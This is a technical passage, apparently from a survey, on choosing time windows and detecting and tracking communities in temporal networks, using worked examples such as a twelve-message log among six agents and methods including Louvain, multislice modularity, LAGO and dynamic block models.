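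In *Modularity-based selection of the number of slices in temporal network clustering*, Seiron, Lindegren and colleagues (2023) asked how many equal slices to cut a record into. They used a version of modularity that scores a whole series of snapshots and adds a reward whenever a unit stays in the same group from one slice to the next. This reward makes the score rise with the number of slices even when the extra slices show nothing new. For example, a snapshot of two trios, with everyone linked within each trio, scores 0.5. By their formula, two identical copies in a row score 0.67, and ten score 0.74.

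To correct for this, they found groups in the real slices, then shuffled the links within each slice, preserving each unit's number of links, and found groups again. They subtracted the shuffled score from the real one and chose the number of slices with the largest difference. In artificial data where two tight clusters repeatedly appeared amid random noise, this corrected score peaked at five slices when the pattern repeated five times and at ten when it repeated ten times. The exact number was not critical, though, since the algorithm recovered the clusters equally well with up to 15 slices in the first case and 25 in the second.

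A different test shows why the best-scoring number of slices may be wrong for counting groups. In this test, five groups were active one after another, and the corrected score was highest for a single slice. One slice correctly shows five distinct groups over the whole record, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how many were active at once. Seiron and colleagues also note that their method favours groups that persist from slice to slice, must place every unit in a group in every slice, and copes poorly with groups that disappear and return. For one of their four real networks, a record of face-to-face contact, the method selected a single slice.

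### Alternatives to equal windows

Windows of equal length are easy to compute and compare, but a boundary can separate two contacts that happened seconds apart. Overlapping windows reduce this problem, though Panayiotou and colleagues found that overlap made little difference to the detection of influence campaigns. They also describe some studies of coordinated accounts that instead place a window around each relevant action, usually lasting between a few seconds and a few minutes. Such windows suit groups defined by their reaction to an event, such as accounts that repost a message as soon as it appears, but they make averages harder to interpret because busy periods generate more windows and so carry more weight.

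Windows can also vary in length with the pace of change. Darst, Granell and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of timescales in evolving complex systems*, extend each new window until its similarity to the previous one peaks, using the same similarity measure as Sekara and colleagues. Similarity rises at first because a longer window picks up more of the contacts seen before, then falls as it picks up mostly new ones. Windows are therefore short when the set of contacts changes quickly and long when it is stable, regardless of the volume of traffic. For Twitter posts about a football tournament, the windows lasted a few hours at most and became extremely short during matches.

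Rossetti and Cazabet describe a related approach based on change points, in which each new snapshot joins the current segment unless its groups differ too much from the segment's. The analyst still has to choose the length of the snapshots. Variable windows also make counts hard to compare, because window length affects the number of groups. If a two-day window has 40 groups and the next window, two weeks long, has 25, the drop may be due entirely to the change in length.

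A fourth option is to let each link fade. Ahmad, Porter and Beguerisse-Díaz (2018), in *Tie-decay temporal networks in continuous time and eigenvector-based centralities*, add 1 to the strength of a tie at every contact and let the strength decay exponentially in between:

strength at time t = sum of e^(−α(t − s)) over all past contacts, where s is the time of each contact

A tie's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its strength, is (ln 2)/α. With a half-life of one hour, a pair that makes contact at 9:00 and again at 10:00 has a tie of strength 1.5 just after the second contact and 0.75 at 11:00. This method has no window boundaries, so nobody has to choose where a window starts.

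Ahmad and colleagues used these ties to rank Twitter accounts by importance. To count groups with them, the analyst must also drop ties below some threshold, because an exponentially fading tie never reaches zero and would otherwise connect two units forever after a single contact. With a half-life of one hour and a threshold of 0.1, a single contact keeps two units linked for about 3 hours and 20 minutes, and repeated contact keeps them linked for longer. The analyst is in effect still choosing a window, but with two settings instead of one.

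*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) applies decay to links between accounts that perform the same action. It uses a separate rate for each type of action and picks each rate by maximising modularity. This may favour fast decay, because modularity tends to be higher in sparse networks and fast decay leaves few strong links. Other methods find groups directly in the time-stamped record and need no window.

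### Where the criteria disagree

Different criteria can give very different answers for the same system. In the Reality Mining study at MIT, about 100 people carried phones that scanned for nearby devices. *Persistence and periodicity in a dynamic proximity network* (2012) looked for regular rhythms in the network and recommended windows of 4.08 hours. Darst and colleagues found a basic time scale of about a week, forty times longer. Part of the gap may arise because they included every device the phones detected, many belonging to people outside the study. But the two methods also measure different things. A daily schedule repeats within hours, while the set of people someone meets may take weeks to change.

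Results for Enron's emails are similarly split. Léo and colleagues put the upper limit on window length at 78 hours, while Darst and colleagues obtained windows of several weeks. The longer windows are reasonable for following how circles of correspondents changed during the company's collapse, but they would hide most of the information about who could have passed news to whom. More data would not settle the disagreement, which is over what a snapshot should preserve: the order of contacts, the daily rhythm, the membership of groups, or the contrast between dense and sparse regions.

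### Sweeping the range

Since the criteria conflict, it is safest to count groups at many window lengths and report all the counts. The analyst can start below the lower limit, double the length at each step, and continue past the upper limit, shifting the starting time several times at each length and recording how much the count changes. *Detecting Stable Communities in Link Streams at Multiple Temporal Scales* (2019) makes varying the scale part of the detection method. It searches for groups separately at each scale, such as 20 minutes, an hour or two weeks, and keeps those that pass a quality threshold, so both short-lived and long-lived groups can appear in the results.

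It also helps to compare a sophisticated method with simple choices of window, since the method is worth using only if it does better than they do. *A supervised approach to time scale detection in dynamic networks* (2017) tests its method against a fixed window that an expert might have picked by hand, a window as long as the whole test record, and a window based on the main rhythm in the number of links.

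Three figures reported beside each count make a bad window easy to spot. If most units are alone, the window is probably too short, although some people do spend most of the day by themselves. If one component contains nearly everyone, the window is probably too long. A lecture also puts everyone in one component, but it does so even in the shortest windows, whereas a component created by pooling appears only as windows lengthen. The range of counts across starting times is harder to interpret. If the count changes only when a window straddles one moment, the groups probably did change then, as they do in the twelve-message log after minute 6. If the count changes wherever the window is placed, the window length is a poor fit for the whole record.

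A flat stretch in the curve is encouraging, but the analyst should check that the groups stay the same across it. In the twelve-message log, two-minute and three-minute windows both give an average of two groups. Every group in the two-minute windows is a pair, but half of the three-minute windows contain one of the original trios.

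## Matching groups from one window to the next

Once the windows are fixed, the simplest way to follow groups through time is to divide each snapshot into groups independently, then link groups in different windows that share members. A chain of linked groups, called a lineage, counts as one group persisting through change. Cazabet and Rossetti class such methods as instant-optimal, because each division only has to suit its own window. Computers can therefore process all the windows in parallel. However, either step can introduce a change that never took place.

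### Dividing each snapshot

Components will serve as groups in a sparse snapshot. To divide a large component into denser parts, analysts most often look for the division with the highest modularity, for which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, give this formula:

Q = (1/2m) × sum of [A_ij − k_i k_j/2m] over all i and j in the same group

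Here A_ij is the number of contacts between units i and j, k_i is the number of contacts that involve i, and m is the total number of contacts. The term k_i k_j/2m is the number of contacts expected between i and j by chance. The calculation is easier by hand if you take the share of contacts that fall inside groups and subtract the square of each group's share of all contact ends, counting two ends per contact.

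Pooling all twelve minutes of the message log puts the six agents in one component, which modularity can divide. Each agent takes part in four contacts, so all six have equal shares of the contact ends. The two obvious divisions score as follows:

- Two trios: 10/12 − 2 × (1/2)² = 1/3
- Three pairs: 8/12 − 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3

Both of the groupings that existed at different times have the highest modularity of any division, so modularity can't determine whether to report three groups or two.

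A large network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so many analysts use the Louvain method, which Blondel and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It starts with every unit in its own group and moves one unit at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises modularity most, until no single move raises it further. It then treats each group as a node and repeats the process until modularity stops rising. The method took 152 minutes to divide a network of 118 million web pages. In the pooled log it produces the three pairs, because putting C and D together raises modularity more than putting either with its former partner.

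The number of groups can depend on how far this process runs. Blondel and colleagues tried the method on a ring of 30 clusters. Each cluster had five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link to the cluster on either side. The first round found all 30 clusters. The second merged them into 15 pairs, because that division has slightly higher modularity (0.888 against 0.876). Maximising modularity can also produce groups in a random network, as Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) note in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later*.

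### Linking groups that share members

The usual measure of shared membership is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of members two groups have in common divided by the number of units that belong to at least one of them. It is 0 for groups with no common members and 1 for identical groups. In the log, the trios of minutes 1 to 6 and the pairs of minutes 7 to 12 have these overlaps:

| | A–B | C–D | E–F |
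|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The analyst then sets a threshold and links every two groups that score above it. An earlier group with no link forward has died, and one with several has split. A later group with no link back is a birth, and one with several is a merger. The same twelve messages give a different history at each of three thresholds:

| Threshold | Links | History | Lineages |
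|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | Both trios die and three pairs are born | 5 |
| 0.5 | Each trio to the pair that keeps two of its members | Both trios shrink and C–D is born | 3 |
| 0.2 | The same two, plus both trios to C–D | Both trios split, and C–D is also a merger | 4 |

The last column uses the rule that each branch of a split has its own lineage, so at a threshold of 0.2 two lineages end in C–D. The number of distinct groups in the record goes from four to three to five as the threshold rises, even though the groups in each window stay the same.

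If no unit can belong to two groups at once, a threshold of 0.5 prevents an analyst from detecting splits or merges, so finding no splits doesn't show whether any occurred. A group's overlap with a successor cannot exceed the share of its members that went there. Those shares add up to at most 1, so only one successor can score above 0.5. For the same reason, only one predecessor can.

Pereira, Lopes and Louçã (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Community Lifecycle Events in Temporal Networks*, argue that the right threshold has to come from outside the network. Contact data alone cannot determine how many members a group must lose before the loss counts as a split. For a team of AI agents, the threshold might be based on the number of agents the task needs.

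Pereira and colleagues also correct the overlap for chance. They subtract the overlap that random movement between groups would give from the observed overlap, then rescale the result so that identical groups still score 1. In the log, two agents drawn at random from six would include, on average, one member of any given trio, and one shared member gives an overlap of 1/4. C–D's overlap with each trio is therefore what chance would produce, and its corrected score is 0. The overlap of 2/3 becomes 0.56. The correction favours the history in which the trios shrink and C–D is born, but only because the population is small. Among 600 agents, chance would give almost no overlap, and 1/4 would barely change.

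### Two early methods

Palla and colleagues matched groups without a threshold. They combined the links from two successive windows into a joint network and found groups in that network too. Their detection method, clique percolation, starts from small sets of units that are all linked to one another and chains together sets that differ by one member. Adding links can enlarge or merge these groups but cannot split them, so every group from either window lies inside exactly one joint group. Within each joint group, they matched earlier groups to later ones in descending order of overlap.

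If single links are the starting sets, this procedure puts all six agents in the log into one joint group. It then matches each trio to the pair that contains two of its members and leaves C–D unmatched. *Analysis of Social Group Dynamics* (2017) says the method's biggest disadvantage is that it depends on clique percolation. The method would not be safe with Louvain, for example, because an extra link can move a unit from one Louvain group to another.

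The threshold method works with any way of finding groups. Greene, Doyle and Cunningham (2011) describe it in *Tracking the Evolution of Communities in Dynamic Social Networks*, a longer version of a 2010 conference paper. They compare each new group with the most recent group in every lineage, even if that group is several windows old. A lineage ends only after a set number of windows without a match, which was three in their tests. A team of agents that is inactive for one window can therefore return without being counted as a new team.

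Greene and colleagues tested thresholds on artificial networks of 15,000 nodes over ten windows, with a known share of nodes changing groups at each step. When 30% or more of the nodes moved at each step, a threshold of 0.5 did worse than pooling all the windows. A threshold of 0.1 recovered the true groups almost perfectly, and its accuracy fell slightly only when half the nodes moved at each step.

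These results support low thresholds in large populations, where unrelated groups rarely share members, but they are a poor guide for six agents, whose groups often overlap by chance. The test measured how well the method recovered each group's membership, which is easier than labelling splits and merges correctly.

### The ship of Theseus

A lineage can continue unbroken while everyone in it changes. Suppose a team of ten agents replaces one of its original members in every window. Successive teams share nine of eleven agents, an overlap of 0.82, which passes any ordinary threshold. The overlap with the original team keeps falling:

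| Windows since the start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the previous team | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Overlap with the original team | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |

By the tenth window no original member remains, though no single step looked like a break. The ship of Theseus poses the same puzzle, and Cazabet and Rossetti add its second half, in which someone builds another ship from the discarded planks. Here, the ten departed agents would come back together as a team. An analyst who matches each window to the previous one would treat the current team as the original and the reunited team as a birth. Matching to the first window gives the opposite answer. Cazabet and Rossetti think such reunions are probably very common, since many groups disband and re-form with the seasons, but most methods match step by step and don't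 account for the resemblance between a reunited group and its earlier form.

Matching a group to the previous window makes sense if the handover must be unbroken, as when each agent passes its files and unfinished tasks to its replacement. Matching to the first window is better for measuring how much of the original team remains. Palla and colleagues measured both kinds of overlap. They used the average overlap between a group's successive states to calculate its rate of turnover, and they found that the overlap between states fell faster with the time separating them in large groups than in small ones.

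A third option is to follow a stable core. If three of the ten agents stay and the other seven are replaced one by one, the overlap with the original team drops to 3/17, or 0.18, but the core is still complete. Following a core works well for small groups like the three physicists' long collaboration, but not for the large, long-lived groups in the same data, which have no permanent core. All three comparisons use only membership, whereas some definitions of a lineage depend on how a group responds to an intervention.

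### A split in computer science

Zhong, Mondragón and Clegg (2026), in *Scalable dynamic community detection on temporal graphs using graph neural networks*, used step-by-step matching to follow groups among 2.3 million computer science authors from 2016 to 2025. Their detection method assigns each author to a group at each publication date, so it needs no preset windows. They set the number of groups at 15,000 after comparing the quality of results for different numbers. For each group, they then looked for the group in the next year that contained the largest proportion of its authors.

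Their chart links groups in adjacent years whenever the Jaccard overlap is large enough, so a group can have more than one successor. With only one successor per group, the chart could show merges but not splits. Two large groups merge early in the period, and the merged group splits around 2020. The two branches then grow into the two largest groups in the network.

Both branches cover a similar mix of subfields, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that one research community split into two that differ in who works with whom rather than in what they study. But an arbitrary cut through a single community would also leave a similar mix on each side. The branches stayed apart for years, which is some evidence of a real split. However, the method clusters all ten years together, so it might carry an arbitrary cut forward.

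They also ran the method five times. The results had an average similarity of 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This suggests that the groups are fairly consistent overall, but an average over 15,000 groups does not show whether the 2020 split appears in every run.

### Splits that never happened

A detection method can create an event even when nobody has changed partners. Suppose five agents exchange messages in a chain, A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E, and do the same in the next window. The modularity is 0.22 whether C is grouped with A and B or with D and E. Most versions of Louvain visit the units in random order, so one run may find the groups ABC and DE, and the next AB and CDE. At a threshold of 0.5, ABC seems to have shrunk and DE to have grown. At 0.1, ABC seems to have split, and CDE seems to have formed by a merger.

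Visiting the units in a fixed order makes the result repeatable, but a tiny change in the data can still change it. In *Static community detection algorithms for evolving networks* (2010), Aynaud and Guillaume made slight changes to networks and compared the results of three detection methods before and after. Removing a single node regularly moved more than 10% of the nodes to a different group. Blondel and colleagues had reported in 2008 that the order of the nodes seemed to make little difference to Louvain's modularity score, but the groups can differ even when the score doesn't, as in the two divisions of the five-agent chain.

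It is especially hard to tell whether a member has really left its group when much of its contact is with outsiders. Palla and colleagues found that members with a larger share of their contact outside their group were more likely to leave it. Detection methods are presumably also most likely to misplace these members, so a false departure can look much like a real one.

Aynaud and Guillaume reduced false events by starting Louvain in each window from the groups it found in the previous one, with a setting that trades stability against the quality of each division. This can also delay or hide real events. Coupling, which rewards keeping a unit in the same group from one window to the next, carries the same risk. *Evaluating Community Detection Algorithms for Progressively Evolving Graphs* (2020) compared several ways of smoothing groups over time and found that none was clearly best. The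 weaknesses it identified were glitches, oversimplification and loss of identity.

### Repeated runs and consensus

The easiest check is to run the detection method many times on the same window, visiting the units in a different order each time. If two runs on one window differ as much as runs on successive windows do, the apparent events are not evidence that the groups changed. An analyst can also repeat the matching for every run and report a split only if it appears in most of them.

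To combine the runs into a consensus, the analyst counts how often each pair of units lands in the same group and keeps together only the pairs that nearly always do. In the five-agent chain, A and B are always together, as are D and E, while C changes sides. The consensus is therefore the same in both windows, A–B and D–E with C alone, and the false event disappears. However, C now counts as a lone unit even though it was in contact with two others. Seifi and Guillaume, in *Community Cores in Evolving Networks*, consider most detection methods too unstable for tracking and instead follow cores, which they found to be much more stable than ordinary communities.

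Repeated runs reveal only the randomness in the method. The contacts are also partly random, since two agents who usually talk may not do so in a particular window. Greene and colleagues describe a check by Rosvall and Bergstrom that addresses this by randomly resampling the network many times and finding groups in each version. Groups that appear in most versions are safer to track.

### Shuffling the times

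Even a stable method applied to reliable contacts will find some differences between windows, because each window holds only a sample of the contacts in the record. To see how many events this sampling produces, the analyst can shuffle the times, as Krings and colleagues did with phone calls. Every contact keeps its pair of units but takes the time of another contact chosen at random. The shuffled record has the same contacts overall and the same number in each window, but no real change over time. The analyst then repeats the detection and matching on many such shuffled records, using the same settings.

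The twelve-message log is small enough for an exact calculation. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve contacts fall in the first window, and only 15, or 1.6%, produce two trios followed by three pairs. The regrouping is therefore unlikely to be an accident of timing, provided the analyst chose the windows before looking at the log. If the analyst tried several window lengths and starting times and kept the clearest result, they need to do the same for each shuffled record.

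In a larger record, if the number of events falls within the range of the shuffled records, it is no evidence that groups changed. A number outside that range may be higher or lower. If real groups hold together better than random samples of the pooled contacts, the real record will have fewer events than the shuffled ones, so it helps to check the overlaps as well. If groups change over time, windows close together should match better than windows far apart, whereas in a shuffled record the distance between windows makes no difference on average.

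Shuffling the times changes only when contacts happen, whereas rewiring the links, as Zhong and colleagues did in their 2024 study, changes who is in contact with whom and so tests something different.

Shuffling also spreads out bursts of contact. A team whose members interact often for an hour and then go quiet may seem to die and return in the real record but stay active throughout the shuffled one, even though its members never changed partners. To separate regrouping from pauses in contact, the analyst can compare only units that are active in both windows, or count splits and merges separately from births and deaths.

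## Finding groups over the whole record at once

Dividing each window separately and then matching the results can produce splits and mergers that never happened. Methods that Rossetti and Cazabet call cross-time instead choose the groups in all windows together, so that a unit changes group only if there is enough evidence in its contacts for the change. These methods need no separate matching step, but they usually have a setting that controls how readily units change group, and this setting affects the count much as a matching threshold does.

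### Joining the copies of each unit

*Community Structure in Time-Dependent, Multiscale, and Multiplex Networks* (Mucha, Richardson and colleagues, 2009) introduced multislice modularity, the best-known cross-time score. The method places a copy of every unit in every window and joins each copy to the same unit's copies in the windows just before and after. The strength of these joins is the coupling, ω. The method then divides all the copies into groups at once, so one group can extend through many windows. A unit changes group when its copies in two successive windows fall in different groups.

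The score for a division is:

Q = (1/2μ) × [sum of (A_ijs − γ_s k_is k_js/2m_s) + sum of C_jsr]

The first sum covers all pairs of units i and j that share a group in window s. It is ordinary modularity, with A, k and m counting only the contacts in that window, except that the resolution γ_s sets the weight given to the contacts expected by chance. A higher resolution increases that weight, which favours smaller groups.

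The second sum adds C_jsr whenever the copies of unit j in windows s and r are in the same group. C_jsr equals ω for neighbouring windows and zero otherwise. The factor 1/2μ divides by the total strength of all contacts and joins, counted from both ends. It is the same for every division, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

The second sum subtracts nothing for chance. Subtracting the expected joins would cancel out the coupling, because a unit always has a join to its own copy and the expected joins would equal the observed ones. To justify this omission, Mucha and colleagues derived the score from a random walk along contacts and joins. In a good division, the walker stays inside a group more often than chance predicts, given the kinds of step available.

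### The twelve-message log at different couplings

We can see the effect of the coupling in the log of twelve messages by using two six-minute windows, setting γ to 1 and omitting the factor 1/2μ. Every agent has two contacts in each window, so the expected contact between any two agents is 2 × 2/12, or 1/3. The sums count each pair of agents in both orders and each agent with itself.

In the first window, each trio contains three contacts, which count as six. Subtracting nine expected terms of 1/3 leaves a score of 3, so the two trios score 6. In the second window, each pair scores 4 − 4/3, so the three pairs score 8. The total before coupling is 14. Each agent that keeps its group adds 2ω, because the sum counts the join in both directions. A and B can continue the first trio, and E and F the second, which adds 8ω.

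Other histories fit the contacts less well but earn more from coupling:

| History | Best score | Values of ω for which it wins | Distinct groups in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trios, then three pairs | 14 + 8ω | Below 4/3 | 3 |
| One agent changes group | 11.33 + 10ω | 4/3 to 5/3 | 2 or 3 |
| No agent changes group | 8 + 12ω | Above 5/3 | 2 or 3 |

When ω is zero, nothing connects the two windows and the record has five groups. Any small positive ω reduces the count to three.

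Between 4/3 and 5/3, four histories tie. In one, D leaves E and F to join A, B and C. In another, D starts alone and C joins D later. Above 5/3, a history of two unchanging trios ties with one of three unchanging pairs. Neither history includes the regrouping after minute 6, which a reader can see at a glance.

The coupling therefore sets how much change the analyst can see, but its effect also depends on the volume of contact. If every agent sent ten times as many messages to the same partners, the two thresholds would rise to 13.3 and 16.7. Halving the window length while keeping the same ω has the opposite effect and makes the groups more rigid, because each window holds fewer contacts and every additional boundary adds another reward for staying in the same group.

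Mucha and colleagues found a similarly strong effect in data on 1,640 university students. Their four slices were kinds of tie instead of periods: Facebook friendships, appearances in photographs, shared rooms and housing preferences. They joined each student's copy in one slice to the same student's copies in the other three.

| Coupling ω | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
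| Communities | 1,036 | 122 | 66 | 49 | 36 | 31 | 16 |
| Students in one community throughout | 0% | 14.0% | 19.9% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 100% |

Most of the drop comes between 0 and 0.1, partly because uncoupled slices cannot share a community. But the count still falls by almost 90% between 0.1 and 1, even though the students and ties are the same.

They also applied the method to voting in the United States Senate from 1789 to 2008, using one slice for each two-year Congress. With ω at 0.5, they found nine communities among 1,884 senators over the whole period. Two correspond closely to the modern Democratic and Republican parties. Only some Congresses had three communities at once, including the one at the start of the Civil War and those that passed the main civil rights acts. The match with known history suggests that the method can follow real groups even when all their members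 are replaced.

### Which changes the coupling hides

In *Community Detection in Temporal Multilayer Networks, with an Application to Correlation Networks*, Bazzi, Porter and colleagues (2015) proved that when ω is small enough, each window keeps a division that would be best for that window alone. The coupling only links these divisions over time and breaks ties between equally good ones. They also proved that when ω is large enough, every window has the same division, one that maximizes the sum of the windows' modularity scores. In the log, the trios and the pairs tie on this sum, as they do when all twelve minutes are pooled.

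Their proofs supply a safe value for each end, but the range between the two can be enormous. The lower value is:

ω = gap / [2N(T − 1)]

Here N is the number of units, T is the number of windows, and the gap is the difference between the best and second-best total scores without coupling. For the log, the gap is 2.67, the formula gives 0.22, and the corresponding upper value is 72. The actual thresholds are 1.33 and 1.67, so although the proofs guarantee that both extremes exist, they help little in choosing a value between them.

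As ω rises, weaker changes disappear first. Bazzi and colleagues give an example with eight units in ten windows, where units 1 to 4 are all linked to one another, as are units 5 to 8. In window 3, unit 5 instead has links to two members of the other group, and in window 6 it has links to all four. They use a simpler baseline, in which chance contact is equally likely between all units. The best division shows both changes when ω is below about 0.83, only the change in window 6 when ω is between there and about 1.8, and neither when ω is higher.

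Hiding changes can be useful. In another of their examples, one unit has three links to a different cluster in each of three windows, but always has two links to the same fourth cluster. If we look at each window alone, the unit seems to move every time. With ω above 1.5, the better of the two histories they compare places it in the fourth cluster throughout. Among AI agents, this could distinguish an agent that changes teams every hour from one that belongs to a single team and takes on short jobs for others.

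They also found that with joins only between neighbouring windows, a group that is empty in one window stays empty in all later ones. If all the members of a team join other groups for an hour and then reunite, the method counts them as a new team. Greene and colleagues' matching rule, which compares new groups with lineages from several windows earlier, could match them to the old team.

Vaiana and Muldoon (2018), in *Resolution Limits for Detecting Community Change in Multilayer Networks*, worked out when the coupling hides a particular merger. Suppose two groups have no contact with each other in one window and form a single group in the next. Modularity can detect the merger only if:

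ω < γ d₁d₂ / (2m × θ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of contact ends in the two groups, 2m is the total for the window, and θ is the number of members in the smaller group, who all have to change group in the merger. Any contact between the groups before the merger lowers the limit. The same limit applies to splits, because the joins have no direction in time.

Vaiana and Muldoon's example has a group of three and a group of seven. Within each group, every member is in contact with every other. The groups have 6 and 42 contact ends, and the rest of the window has 12. The formula gives a limit of 1.4γ. They print 0.6γ, which is the result if the seven members of the larger group change identity. But under their own rule the larger group keeps its identity, because that carries a smaller penalty.

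The limit falls sharply in a busy record. If the rest of the window had 10,000 contact ends instead of 12, the limit for the same two groups would be about 0.008γ, even though the groups would be just as distinct and their merger just as complete. With a single ω for a large system, the method can therefore detect mergers between large groups but miss those between small teams.

Inactive units cause the opposite problem. Vaiana and Muldoon describe a record in which nobody has any contact until the last window, when everyone is in contact with everyone else. With any positive ω, the best division puts all units in one group from the start, because including their inactive copies doesn't lower the quality score and the coupling term raises it. A team that was active for one hour could therefore be counted in every hour of the day. An analyst can avoid this by counting a group in a window only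 if its members have contacts there.

### Groups without windows

A score can also apply directly to time-stamped contacts. Longitudinal modularity, or L-modularity, is one such score. Brabant, Bonifati and Cazabet (2025), in *Discovering Communities in Continuous-Time Temporal Networks by Optimizing L-Modularity*, developed the first algorithm for maximising it, called LAGO. In words, the score is:

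Q = (1/2m) × [contacts inside groups − contacts expected inside groups − ω × number of changes of group]

The first two terms count each contact from both ends, as in ordinary modularity. A unit's number of changes is the number of groups it visits minus one. Here, a higher ω favours stable groups by penalising these changes. Higher coupling in multislice modularity also favours stable groups, but does so by rewarding units for staying.

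The expected number of contacts between units u and v in a group is the usual k_u k_v/2m, multiplied by a share of the record's length. Brabant and colleagues use two versions of this share:

- Joint membership uses the group's whole lifetime, even for members who are present only briefly. It suits groups whose members mostly stay throughout.
- Mean membership uses √(T_u × T_v)/T, where T_u and T_v are the times the two units spend in the group and T is the length of the record. It allows members to come and go more freely.

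Under either version, extending a membership into a period without contacts cannot raise the score. Memberships therefore run from a unit's first contact in a group to its last, so a team cannot extend into hours when it was inactive.

The choice of ω still affects the number of groups found in the log. With mean membership and without the factor 1/2m, treating the two trios and three pairs as five separate groups scores 18.2 − 6ω. Treating A–B and E–F as continuations of the trios scores 15.4 − 2ω, which is higher when ω is above about 0.7.

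LAGO adapts the Louvain method to search for high-scoring groups:

1. It places each unit at each moment of contact in a separate group.
2. It tries moving each of these into the group of the unit's partner at that moment, or into the group the unit belongs to at its previous or next contact. It makes the move that raises the score most.
3. When no move helps, it repeats the process with whole groups.
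4. Most versions also revisit earlier choices by moving single contacts or small parts of groups.

Brabant and colleagues compared 14 versions of LAGO on artificial records. In a simple test with no contact between groups, LAGO recovered the planted groups well. Mean membership worked better than joint membership, even though the planted groups fitted the assumptions of joint membership more closely. They think this happened because the search got stuck more easily with joint membership. In a more varied test, the versions that never revisited earlier choices were fastest but reached the lowest scores.

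They also analysed one day of face-to-face contact among 72 pupils in three primary school classes. The record has 1,555 time steps, so multislice modularity must assign 111,960 copies of pupils to groups, one for each pupil at each step, while LAGO assigns only the 28,904 that have a contact. LAGO assigned one pupil to 11 groups over the day. The first three each lasted about an hour, the length of a lesson, and consisted mostly of classmates. Five more occurred during the lunch break and included pupils from all three classes.

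Brabant and colleagues judged these groups more meaningful than those from multislice modularity, but their judgement is fairly weak evidence. They compared the results by eye, for a single pupil, without knowing the true groups. They also applied the multislice method to very short time steps, for which it was not designed. The figure of 11 depends on the penalty, which they set at 15. A higher penalty would favour combining the three morning groups of classmates into one.

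*Generalized L-Modularity for Community Detection Beyond Simple Temporal Networks* (Brabant, Bonifati and Cazabet, 2026) extends the score to contacts that have a direction, a strength or a duration, and to contacts that leave one node and reach the other later. It also adds a resolution parameter, γ. One test used bicycle trips between 46 docking stations in New York on a Monday morning. LAGO found 15 groups when each trip linked its two stations for the whole ride, and seven when each trip linked the first station at departure to the second at arrival. An analyst faces the same choice with AI agents if one agent sends a task and another returns the result twenty minutes later.

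A method without time windows still makes at least two assumptions about time, one of which is the value of ω. Brabant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose ω or γ. For votes in the Eurovision Song Contest, setting both to the default of 1 gave many small groups, so they raised both to 4 to make the results easier to interpret.

The other assumption is that chance contact occurs at the same rate throughout the record. Suppose people in an office choose their partners at random, but only during an eight-hour working day within a 24-hour record. A single group containing everyone for those eight hours has all the contacts but only a third of those expected by chance over the full day. With γ at 1 and no changes of group, its score is 0.67. If the record covered only the working day, the same group would score zero. The start and end of the record act somewhat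 like a window, and the daily rhythm can look like evidence of a group. Brabant and colleagues suggest baselines that account for daily rhythms and bursts as future work.

### Models of how groups change

Dynamic block models describe how the record could have arisen. Each unit has a hidden group label, and the probability of contact between two units depends on their labels. In a simple version, each unit keeps its label from one window to the next with probability ρ and otherwise gets a new one at random. The analyst looks for the labels and probabilities that make the record most likely. The persistence ρ plays much the same role as coupling, but the analyst can estimate it from the data.

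This is an important advantage, but the models are less convenient for counting groups. Brabant and colleagues point out that snapshot versions usually fix the number of groups in advance, and that most versions without snapshots never let a unit change group. The dynamic infinite relational model, however, needs no preset number of groups and can represent their births, deaths, splits and mergers.

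Block models also make it possible to ask whether the record contains enough information to find the groups at all. Ghasemian, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks*, derived a limit below which no efficient method can do better than guessing. For two equally large groups in a large network observed over many windows, the groups are detectable only if:

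c × a² > (1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

Here c is the average number of partners per unit in a window, and a is the share of a unit's contacts inside its group minus the share outside. The model draws the contacts afresh in each window.

Suppose each unit has four partners per window and 70% of contacts are inside groups. Then a is 0.4 and the left side is 0.64. With a single window, ρ is effectively zero and the right side is 1, so the groups are undetectable. With many windows, they become detectable once ρ exceeds about 0.47. At that threshold, about 73% of units stay in the same group from one window to the next, including those that draw their old label again.

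A method that divides each window separately would fail here even though the record contains enough information, which is a reason to analyse the whole record at once. The calculation also shows a limit on what a better choice of window can achieve. When windows are short compared with the time between changes, halving their length halves both sides of the condition, so the length cancels out and the condition depends on how many contacts a unit has between one draw of a label and the next. With a at 0.4, that number must average more than 1/0.16, or about six. If units regroup faster than that, no choice of window will recover the groups in this model.

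Other regularities in the data can lower the limit. *Random graph models for dynamic networks* (2016) considers links that can persist from one snapshot to the next. If links inside groups last longer or shorter than links between groups, the difference helps identify the groups. Its algorithm found groups well below the usual limit for a single snapshot, but only when there were many snapshots.

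### Tests with planted histories

Real records rarely come with a reliable list of groups and events, so researchers test methods on artificial records with known histories. For *DynBenchmark*, Brisson, Bothorel and Duminy (2025) built a generator of groups that appear, grow, shrink, merge, split and disappear. They created 9,600 histories, each with ten groups over ten snapshots. The groups averaged about 50 members, and the share of members who stayed from one snapshot to the next varied from 25% to 100%.

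One study tested Louvain and two methods based on random walks, Infomap and Walktrap. All three divided each snapshot separately and then matched the groups across snapshots, so the results describe the older approach that whole-record methods aim to improve on. Even when only a quarter of members stayed at each step, Louvain and Walktrap tracked movements between groups well, scoring about 0.9 for similarity to the true movements, where 1 is perfect. Infomap scored about 0.6.

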